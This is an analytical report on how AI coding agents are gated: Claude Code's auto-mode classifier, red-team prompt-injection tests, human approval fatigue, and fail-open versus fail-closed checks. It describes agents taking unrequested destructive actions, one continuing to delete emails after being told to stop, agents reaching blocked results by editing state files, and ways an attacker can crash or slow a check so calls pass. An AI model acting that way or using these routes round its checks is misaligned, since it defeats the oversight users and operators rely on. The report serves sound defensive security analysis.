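Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks it had not shared. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

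Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the results on the attacks Apollo withheld are better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for those attacks. It also doesn't report whether the stronger classifier refused more harmless calls, or who paid for the pilot.

Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

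| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, they resisted all but about two of 2,160 attempts with the permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more to stop, and it reduced successful attacks from 137 of 720 to 42. The gap between the two products is therefore probably due more to the models than to the reviewers.

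The attacks targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none were adapted to the models tested. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, which left out safeguards in the extensions that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result. The test covered only prompt injection, so it doesn't measure overeager actions, where the launch figures were weakest.

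### From opt-in preview to default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

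Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the change. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. This comparison may overstate the effect of auto mode, because teams that adopt a new feature early could differ from the rest in other ways.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In Claude Code, it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose authors checked it against the software on 12 November. Users who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

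Claude Code lets a model judge actions by default when a user is at the keyboard, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Sessions there start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most consequential actions. Scripted runs, such as nightly jobs, also start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Anthropic explains that because nobody is present to answer during these runs, Claude Code by default denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it.

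### Independent tests with worse results

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch, using 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, extent or risk is not, like the request to clean up old branches. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the reason is that the classifier never examines the second tier, edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same result by editing a file that records the system's state. In clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. Anthropic exempts these edits because version control can undo them, but this doesn't help if another program acts on the edited file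 first.

The classifier also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did examine. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and refused 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it blocked a slightly smaller share of dangerous actions than of harmless ones. Because m + f is just over 1, no value of p would make the classifier the option with the lowest expected loss.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to a difference in workload. That seems right, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and Anthropic had already found that the classifier's main weakness was judging what a user had consented to. They also tested an earlier version of the classifier, from before Apollo's attacks, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind it. The result is still a warning for anyone who gives an agent vague instructions, as many people do.

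A second independent test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a weakness that clearer instructions wouldn't fix. The text of a command may not reveal its effect. The same routine clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. The team ran 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky development requests, and 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly destroys a file. Under auto mode, 14.8% of the first set and 62.7% of the second ended in harm, compared with 19.7% and 71.6% without any approval step.

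The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in a sandbox first and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 10.0% in the first set and 6.9% in the second.

Giving the reviewer the report reduced both harm and unnecessary blocking, which a stricter judge wouldn't have achieved. Wu and colleagues paired each task containing a hidden danger with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. When their reviewer saw only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

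The test is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use, because the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, not on Anthropic's models. The researchers were also comparing auto mode with a system of their own. Caper works only for effects that a sandbox can contain. The invoice company can't try out a bank transfer, for example. It could try an edit on a copy of its supplier database, but the report would show only that an account number had changed, not whether the new account belonged to the supplier.

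### A probabilistic judge and the fixed rules around it

When auto mode launched, Willison objected that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature". A classifier may approve a call it refused yesterday, while a fixed rule always treats the same call the same way, so a company can state in advance what its agent may do. Willison wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. He also noticed that auto mode let agents install any software a project already listed, so it would not stop an attacker who had tampered with that software.

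In August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a helper program that steals data. Because fetching a helper is ordinary work, he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch the attack. Pik (2026) describes the problem more generally in *Claude Code Auto Mode*: an attacker might get the agent to propose a call that fits the user's request perfectly, leaving the classifier no reason to block it. Pik's company, Backslash, sells controls to put around such classifiers.

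The companies don't dispute the premise. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. They and Anthropic answer that the judge works alongside fixed rules. Codex keeps its sandbox whether a person or a model reviews the requests. In Claude Code, an organisation can write deny rules that apply before the classifier receives the call, and neither the classifier nor the user can override them. A user can also require a prompt for particular commands.

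Anthropic has added rules it calls hard denies, which cover actions such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. The classifier should refuse these actions even if the user asks for them, so it does not have to judge whether the user consented, which it often gets wrong. However, a hard deny is written in ordinary English, which the classifier has to interpret, so it is firmer than the other instructions but still probabilistic. The classifier has to recognise that an action sends data out before it can refuse.

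Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

Rules that match commands have the opposite weakness. They always apply when they match, but Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval before the agent sends changes to a server misses the same command written with an extra option. Fixed rules are therefore most reliable where an action has only one name. The invoice company could deny `edit_supplier_record` outright, keep its rule on who may receive payments, and let a classifier judge less dangerous calls such as renaming files or drafting emails. A coding agent with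 a shell has no short list of named actions to write rules for, so its safety depends more on the judge and on what the sandbox keeps out of reach.

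## Whether asking a person is a safe default

An agent can also handle an unclassified action by asking its user for approval, as Claude Code did by default before auto mode. The action runs only if the user agrees, so the safety of this default depends on how often the user refuses actions that should not run.

### What a person can add

The user knows what they meant. Someone who typed "clean up old branches" can say at once whether that included the shared server, while a classifier can only infer it from four words. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) adds that people bring context, preferences and expertise, and can respond to unexpected events. They can also get more information, for example by phoning a supplier.

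*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising an agent while it works, because reviewing only the finished output doesn't reliably catch mistakes, and by then some can't be undone.

People also carry the responsibility for what their agents do, so it seems fair to ask them before the agent acts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

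These arguments assume that the person reads the request and thinks about it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The dispute is over how many users are that careful.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

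The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore both blocked 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
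| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table is evidence against the idea that people notice what a machine misses. Testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier let through and about 15% of the 937 it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where a human check was most needed. A system that refused every command stopped by either the testers or the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

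Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of that fall, but it can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command when they had just started. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap, so people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had seen 50 prompts.

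Chance isn't a serious worry with this many testers, since the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger problem, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no stake in the code. A careless approval wouldn't hurt them. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder, though we can't tell from the study how much harder. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing in the environment was real.

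The study also used only clearly dangerous commands and left out ambiguous ones, on which the classifier did no better than chance in Ji and colleagues' test. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

### How users get rid of the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they don't accept everything an agent puts in front of them. Some of the difference between the two rejection rates must come from what users are being asked, since they can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

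Many users have found ways to avoid being asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had handwritten a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Depending on whether those are percentages of all active users or only of users with rules, either nearly all or about half of the handwritten rules let the agent run arbitrary code. 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

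A strict default can produce a permissive system. Suppose a developer's agent asks to run a Python test script. The developer approves, gets the same question twenty minutes later, and writes a rule that permits Python. The rule also covers any Python program the agent writes for itself, including one that deletes a database. The rule is still in the settings file the next month, after the developer has forgotten it. The official default is still to ask, but few dangerous commands trigger the question.

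If agents never ask for approval in a quarter of sessions, and users in the rest catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate, asking stops roughly 10% of dangerous commands. Allow rules would lower that share. A classifier with a high miss rate could still stop more, because fewer people would want to turn it off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports had both problems. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

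### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison of people with auto mode uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. According to Anthropic, the gap held at every severity level it tested.

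Those are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would produce serious harm at the same rate. Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand would have done their most dangerous work in manual mode. The comparison is consistent with the experiment with the testers but adds little support for its result.

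### Independent evidence on attention

Studies from outside the company mostly rely on developers' accounts of their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so developers are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

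In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. An unread approval isn't always a mistake, since many requests are familiar and low-risk, but the survey weakens the case for relying on better-informed users alone to fix the problem.

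Scrutiny also appears to decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% of their earliest reviews to 42.4% of their latest, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, reviewers in those projects became less willing to approve code written by people, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved, though, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. Reviewing finished code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

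Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, offer a possible explanation for the missed dangers. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a check fail visibly, but when faulty code passed its checks, they often missed the fault and felt confident anyway. A permission prompt resembles the second case, because nothing has gone wrong yet when the person approves the action.

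Only Anthropic's experiment measured a decline within a single session. Wu and colleagues list that effect as a hypothesis for future research.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones

People who still favour asking can reply that these studies condemn constant prompts, and that a person who gets three requests a day will read them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simulation. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

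r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 62% after 44 requests, and only 20% from 65 onwards. On a set of 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. In this model, asking about everything is less safe than asking about some things.

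Frequent approval requests also give attackers an opening. If the system asks about 88% of routine actions, an attacker who slips in 50 harmless ones adds 44 requests to the reviewer's load and then has about a 40% chance of getting a malicious action approved. If it asks about 26%, the reviewer sees only 13 of them and is not yet tired.

All of this follows from the curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The curve also starts at 100%, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. If real reviewers begin that low, cutting the number of prompts could bring them back from 5% to 17%, but any further gain would require better prompts.

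An experiment with 113 people who don't work in software suggests that clearer prompts can help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

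That is more than four times the testers' rate, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly. More than a third of the actions in Yan's day were overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert. Some of the overreach was as mild as an unrequested call to the airport.

Yan's other two groups are less encouraging. In one, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't refute Turan, but it does suggest that cutting prompts helps only when there were too many.

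The last group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% of all overreach. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of these they approved it. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding, because it settles nothing in advance. The participants' choices had no real consequences, and Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gave a similar result.

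It is easier to change what an approval prompt shows than to change the person reading it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most products show the raw command on a single line, which tells users less than a plan or a before-and-after comparison of the file. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected before-and-after comparisons were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. The summary of effects that helped Caper's reviewing model might also help a person, but Wu and colleagues consider this untested.

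Users already save their attention for certain requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A simple comparison supports this habit. Let c be the share of harmful actions the person catches and a the cost of one prompt. With p again the chance of harm and H the loss, and leaving aside wrong refusals, asking is better than permitting when

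p × c × H > a.

Suppose a prompt costs ten cents of a developer's time and the developer is no better than Anthropic's testers, so c = 0.136. On the live server from earlier, where H is €10,000, asking is worthwhile if more than one action in 13,600 is harmful. In the throwaway container, where H is €10, more than one in 14 would have to be harmful. Even an inattentive reviewer is therefore worth consulting about a live server if nothing better is available. Prompts about the container would mostly use up the developer's attention, lowering c for the important request.

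For the invoice agent, a prompt that shows only `edit_supplier_record` and an account number is easy to approve too quickly. A better prompt would show that the number came from an email address the company doesn't know, and would require the employee to check with the supplier before approving. That is a lot to ask for every action, but reasonable for one or two a month. On a Friday evening, nobody may be available to ask, so the edit would have to wait.

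### Watching instead of approving

Some users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. That could be a sensible use of attention, but it only works if the agent is slow enough to interrupt, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop.

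At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about how much human involvement is realistic. Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop", MeriTalk (2026) reported. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let AI tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet wanted the employees responsible for an agent to have a kill switch.

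The two officials may disagree less than they seem to, because Phogat's rule doesn't say how often the person has to act. If the person must approve every step, the evidence is against the rule, and an understaffed agency would probably get the quick approvals seen in Anthropic's experiment. If a named person decides only on the few irreversible actions, Rojas's objection about resources mostly no longer applies. His own plan depends on privileges tight enough that an agent can't do anything irreversible between reports.

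## Stopping or carrying on when the check fails

An enforcement point may receive the wrong verdict from a classifier or a person, or no verdict at all. When no verdict arrives, some vendors' products stop by default, while similar products from other vendors carry on.

### What the enforcement point sees

Many coding agents let companies add checks as hooks, which are small programs that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. Other companies send the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate program that inspects it. Either kind of check can fail in at least eight ways.

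| Failure | What the enforcement point sees |
|---|---|
| Service unreachable | A refused connection or a network error, for example during a restart |
| Timeout | No reply before the deadline |
| Server error | An error code in place of a verdict |
| Malformed reply | Text it can't parse |
| Missing verdict | A readable reply with no decision in it |
| Missing or corrupt policy | Often nothing unusual, because the check runs with fewer rules or never starts |
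| Crash | An unexpected exit code, or a program that didn't start |
| Uncovered route | Nothing, because the call never went to the check |

Missing policies are easy to overlook. If a hook file for GitHub's coding agent Copilot contains invalid JSON, Copilot rejects the whole file, loads the others, and runs without the rejected file's checks. The command-line version prints a warning at start-up.

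A system can also treat a crashed check as an ordinary result. In Claude Code, a hook that ends with exit code 2 blocks the action. Code 1 usually doesn't, even though it is the conventional Unix failure code, and Anthropic tells people who write policy hooks to use 2. If the hook's file path is mistyped, the hook never runs and, as with code 1, the user sees an error notice and the action goes ahead.

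Sometimes a check fails but still returns an approval. A Cursor user had a hook that refused a command in a manual test but allowed it in real use. According to a reply in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Cursor on Windows put an invisible character in front of the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't parse the data, and its error handler returned "allow". Because Cursor received a valid approval, its option to block commands when a hook fails was not triggered.

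### The Friday timeout under each setting

In the invoice example, the agent proposes adding a new bank account to a supplier's record while the policy server is down. The enforcement point sends its query and waits until the deadline passes.

A fail-open design logs a warning and runs the edit. The agent then proposes paying €18,400 into the new account. If the server is still down, that payment also runs, without being checked against the rule that bans paying an account changed in the last 14 days. If the server has recovered, the rule stops the payment, so whether the company loses the money depends on how long the restart takes. The new account stays on record after the outage, so once the 14 days have passed, a second invoice from the same sender would satisfy every payment rule.

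A fail-closed design refuses the edit, and then the eleven payments to long-standing suppliers. Its error message should distinguish an outage from a prohibition, since it makes sense for the agent to retry after an outage. If the server returns within half an hour, the agent can resubmit everything. The payments then go through, but default deny still refuses the edit because no rule allows it. If the server stays down past Monday's deadline, the suppliers will be paid late.

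### Cisco's case for failing open

Cisco announced DefenseClaw, an open-source security framework for agents, in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco's *What is DefenseClaw?* describes it as a layer between a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, and the rest of the world. DefenseClaw inspects prompts and tool calls through a gateway that runs beside the agent.

Cisco's *Fail modes* divides failures into two groups with separate settings. The first covers an unreachable gateway, meaning a network error or a server error. The second covers bad responses, where the gateway rejects the request as invalid, sends JSON that the hook can't parse, or leaves out the action to take. As of May 2026, the tool call went ahead by default in both cases, with a warning. DefenseClaw also records bad responses in a log of hook failures.

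Cisco argues for letting calls through during an outage because disabling a developer's tool over a restart is "worse UX than a brief observability gap". This is persuasive for a laptop, where the gateway may restart several times a week, the developer is there to see the warning, and many of the agent's mistakes are reversible. Developers may also remove DefenseClaw if their tool keeps stopping, which would leave them with no check at all. But "observability gap" understates the loss, because DefenseClaw can block calls as well as record them.

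The argument for carrying on is weaker when the check returns a bad answer than when it is restarting. Cisco writes that bad answers probably come from a misconfiguration that the operator "should hear about loudly", and that blocking makes the fault impossible to ignore. A restart ends by itself, but a misconfigured gateway could let every call through until somebody reads the log. Cisco still recommends the open setting, which lets calls through, for most users.

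Cisco's advice depends on the deployment. For laptops, build machines and production systems with best-effort protection, it recommends allowing calls both after a bad answer and during an outage. For stricter production systems with a single customer, it recommends blocking calls after a bad answer but allowing them during an outage. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated services with several customers, whose operators should also have someone paged as soon as the gateway goes down.

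DefenseClaw still has an older option, `fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed", but the hooks ignore it. An administrator who reads only that line could believe that failures block calls, when both working settings let the calls through.

GitHub gives a similar reason for letting a call proceed when a Copilot hook times out: "a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls or work". Mend's *Error handling* documents a library of guardrails, or content checks, that also continues by default. The library marks the result as a failed execution so the developer's code can handle it. Mend calls this mode "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the opposite policy, so buyers should ask what happens to the call when a check fails rather than rely on the name.

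### Designs that fail closed

Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice wrong refusals also applies to broken checks. If a hook fails closed, a mistyped path blocks the first call the hook should have checked, and somebody fixes the path that day. If it fails open, the same mistake leaves the policy unenforced, and users may learn to ignore the error notice.

AISIX, a gateway that relays traffic between applications and model providers, now blocks requests by default when a guardrail calls an outside service and the service doesn't respond, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation. Before version 0.11.0, it let those requests through by default. Operators can restore the old behavior for individual guardrails. Requests blocked for this reason return the code `guardrail_unavailable`, and AISIX's metrics separate outages from ordinary policy blocks, so operators can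 tell why work has stopped.

Claude Code's auto mode also fails closed. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies an action if the server's verdict is missing because the reply breaks off, is unreadable or takes too long. If the server doesn't offer reviews for a session, Claude Code sends the actions to its own classifier instead.

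Failing closed only works if the check always runs. A developer known as cdot65 wrote a plugin that connects the agent OpenClaw to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* says the plugin blocks by default when a scan fails, but rejects any configuration that combines this setting with letting the model decide whether to scan, because the setting has no effect if the model skips the scan.

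The same developer chose the opposite default when connecting the scanning service to Cursor, letting work continue if a scan can't be completed. cdot65's *Design Decisions* calls security scanning there "a guardrail, not a gate" and considers it unacceptable to block a developer's work because of infrastructure problems. That makes sense if the scanner supplements other protections. If a company relies on the scanner to stop an irreversible action, the action should be blocked when the scan can't be completed.

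A fail-closed check can block actions it was meant to allow. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor 3.4.17, from May 2026, treated an empty reply from a hook as invalid and blocked the action. Earlier versions had treated an empty reply as approval. If this one user's report is right, the update made hooks that approved actions with an empty reply block every action they checked.

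### What products do by default

The table shows whether a failed check stops the call by default. It reflects the vendors' documentation as of November 2026 for Claude Code, Copilot and AISIX, September for Cursor and May for DefenseClaw.

| Check | No answer | Crash or server error | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseClaw gateway | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Cursor hook | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
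| Claude Code hook | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Copilot command hook | Proceeds | Blocked | Proceeds |
| AISIX guardrail that calls a service | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code auto mode, reviewed by the server | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These rows have exceptions. For instance, Claude Code blocks the call if a check written with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, times out. Copilot hooks that send the call to a web address let the call proceed after a server error.

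A call that "proceeds" after a hook fails must still pass any other permission checks before it runs. A user at a terminal may get a prompt, and a scripted Claude Code run in Manual mode would refuse a call that needed approval, even if a hook had failed open. Copilot's cloud agent, however, grants all tool permissions in advance, so a hook that times out there may have been the only check. Anthropic may have set opposite defaults for hooks and auto mode because hooks usually have another check behind them, while auto mode replaces the prompt.

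Claude Code and Cursor let users choose, for each hook, to block an action if the hook fails. Cursor's *Hooks* calls this option `failClosed` and recommends it for hooks that are critical to security. Claude Code's `onFailure` option, which requires version 2.1.295 or later, does the same for command and web hooks. Anthropic suggests testing it by setting the option, leaving the script missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should refuse.

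Copilot doesn't offer a choice between stopping and carrying on when a hook times out. The call proceeds, even if an administrator installed the hook as company policy. A company that needs to guarantee that no call proceeds unchecked must therefore make its hook script finish within the time limit, 30 seconds by default, and refuse the call if the script's query to a policy server takes too long.

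### The exposure in invented numbers

Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 calls a day, one call in 10,000 is harmful, and the check is down for 0.1% of calls. The check catches every harmful call it examines. All of these numbers are invented. If failures have nothing to do with which calls are harmful, a fail-open design lets through

10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.001 = 0.001 harmful calls a day,

or about one in 1,000 days. Failing closed would stop that call, but would also refuse ten calls a day, or about 10,000 over the same 1,000 days.

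With the earlier live-server figures of €10,000 for a harmful call and €1 for a wrong refusal, failing open loses €10,000 over 1,000 days and failing closed loses €9,999. In a throwaway container, where a harmful call costs €10, failing open is far cheaper.

Better uptime for the check would reduce the expected losses from stopping and from carrying on by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which setting is better. The choice depends on how much harm a call can do and how often calls are harmful.

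The independent failures in this example also add little risk compared with the check's own mistakes. A classifier that missed 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did on real overeager actions at launch, would let through about 170 harmful calls in those 1,000 days, and outages would add about one more.

A long outage has different effects from many short gaps, even when the average downtime is the same. A check that is down for 0.1% of 1,000 days could be down for one whole day. If it fails closed, all 10,000 calls that day are lost, and each may cost more than €1 because deadlines pass and other work waits for the results. If it fails open, the chance of at least one harmful call that day is about 63%. In a three-second gap the software has to decide alone, but a day-long outage gives people time to approve urgent calls by hand or let some harmless kinds of call run unchecked until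 the service returns.

### When an attacker causes the failure

The calculation changes if harmful calls and failures tend to coincide. Let q be the share of harmful calls that arrive while the check is down. The agent in the example makes one harmful call a day, so a fail-open design lets through an average of q harmful calls a day. If failures are independent of harmful calls, q is 0.001. An attacker who can break the check whenever a harmful call arrives raises q to 1, and one harmful call gets through every day. An attacker who succeeds one time in 20 gets a call through about every 20 days, 50 times as often as with independent failures.

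One extra failure of the check a day would hardly show in uptime figures. It would raise the daily number of unchecked calls from ten to eleven and the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

An attacker might make the check fail by overloading the service that runs it, or by supplying content that crashes it or takes too long to examine. A fault in a Cursor hook suggests how content could do this. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that Cursor had run a command after a hook meant to deny it returned invalid JSON. The proposed fix was to build the hook's output with a tool that escapes special characters, which suggests that characters in the command had made the JSON invalid. If so, whoever influenced the command could also have stopped the hook from blocking it. Someone replied that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks, but Cursor's documentation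 still listed it as the default in September 2026.

Whether a call is blocked can depend on how a product classifies the failure. DefenseClaw treats a server error like an unreachable gateway, so if a request made the gateway return an internal error, the call would go ahead even in the stricter production set-up, which blocks only after bad answers. To stop it, an operator would need the setting that blocks calls when the gateway is unreachable.

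Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a Splunk guide, has a similar gap. It recommends failing closed when a safety check times out, but letting the request through with an urgent alert when a check exceeds its budget of 200 milliseconds. These can be the same event at the enforcement point. If a company applies the second rule to a safety check, an attacker can get a request through just by slowing the check down.

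If the agent fails closed, such an attacker can still stop it from working. That is the better outcome for the invoice company, because somebody will notice the unpaid suppliers and can pay them on Monday, while a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. For a hospital agent that orders urgent supplies, stopping could do more harm than carrying on.

### Making failures rarer and less costly

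A second policy server makes failed checks rarer, but the benefit is limited because servers often fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty policy update. Suppose there are 10,000 calls a day and each server is down for 0.1% of them. If the failures are independent, both servers are down for one call in a million, or one call every 100 days. If a tenth of each server's downtime has a shared cause, both are down for about 0.01% of calls, or one call a day. The second server then cuts failures by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. It offers almost no protection against content that crashes the software, because both servers run the same software.

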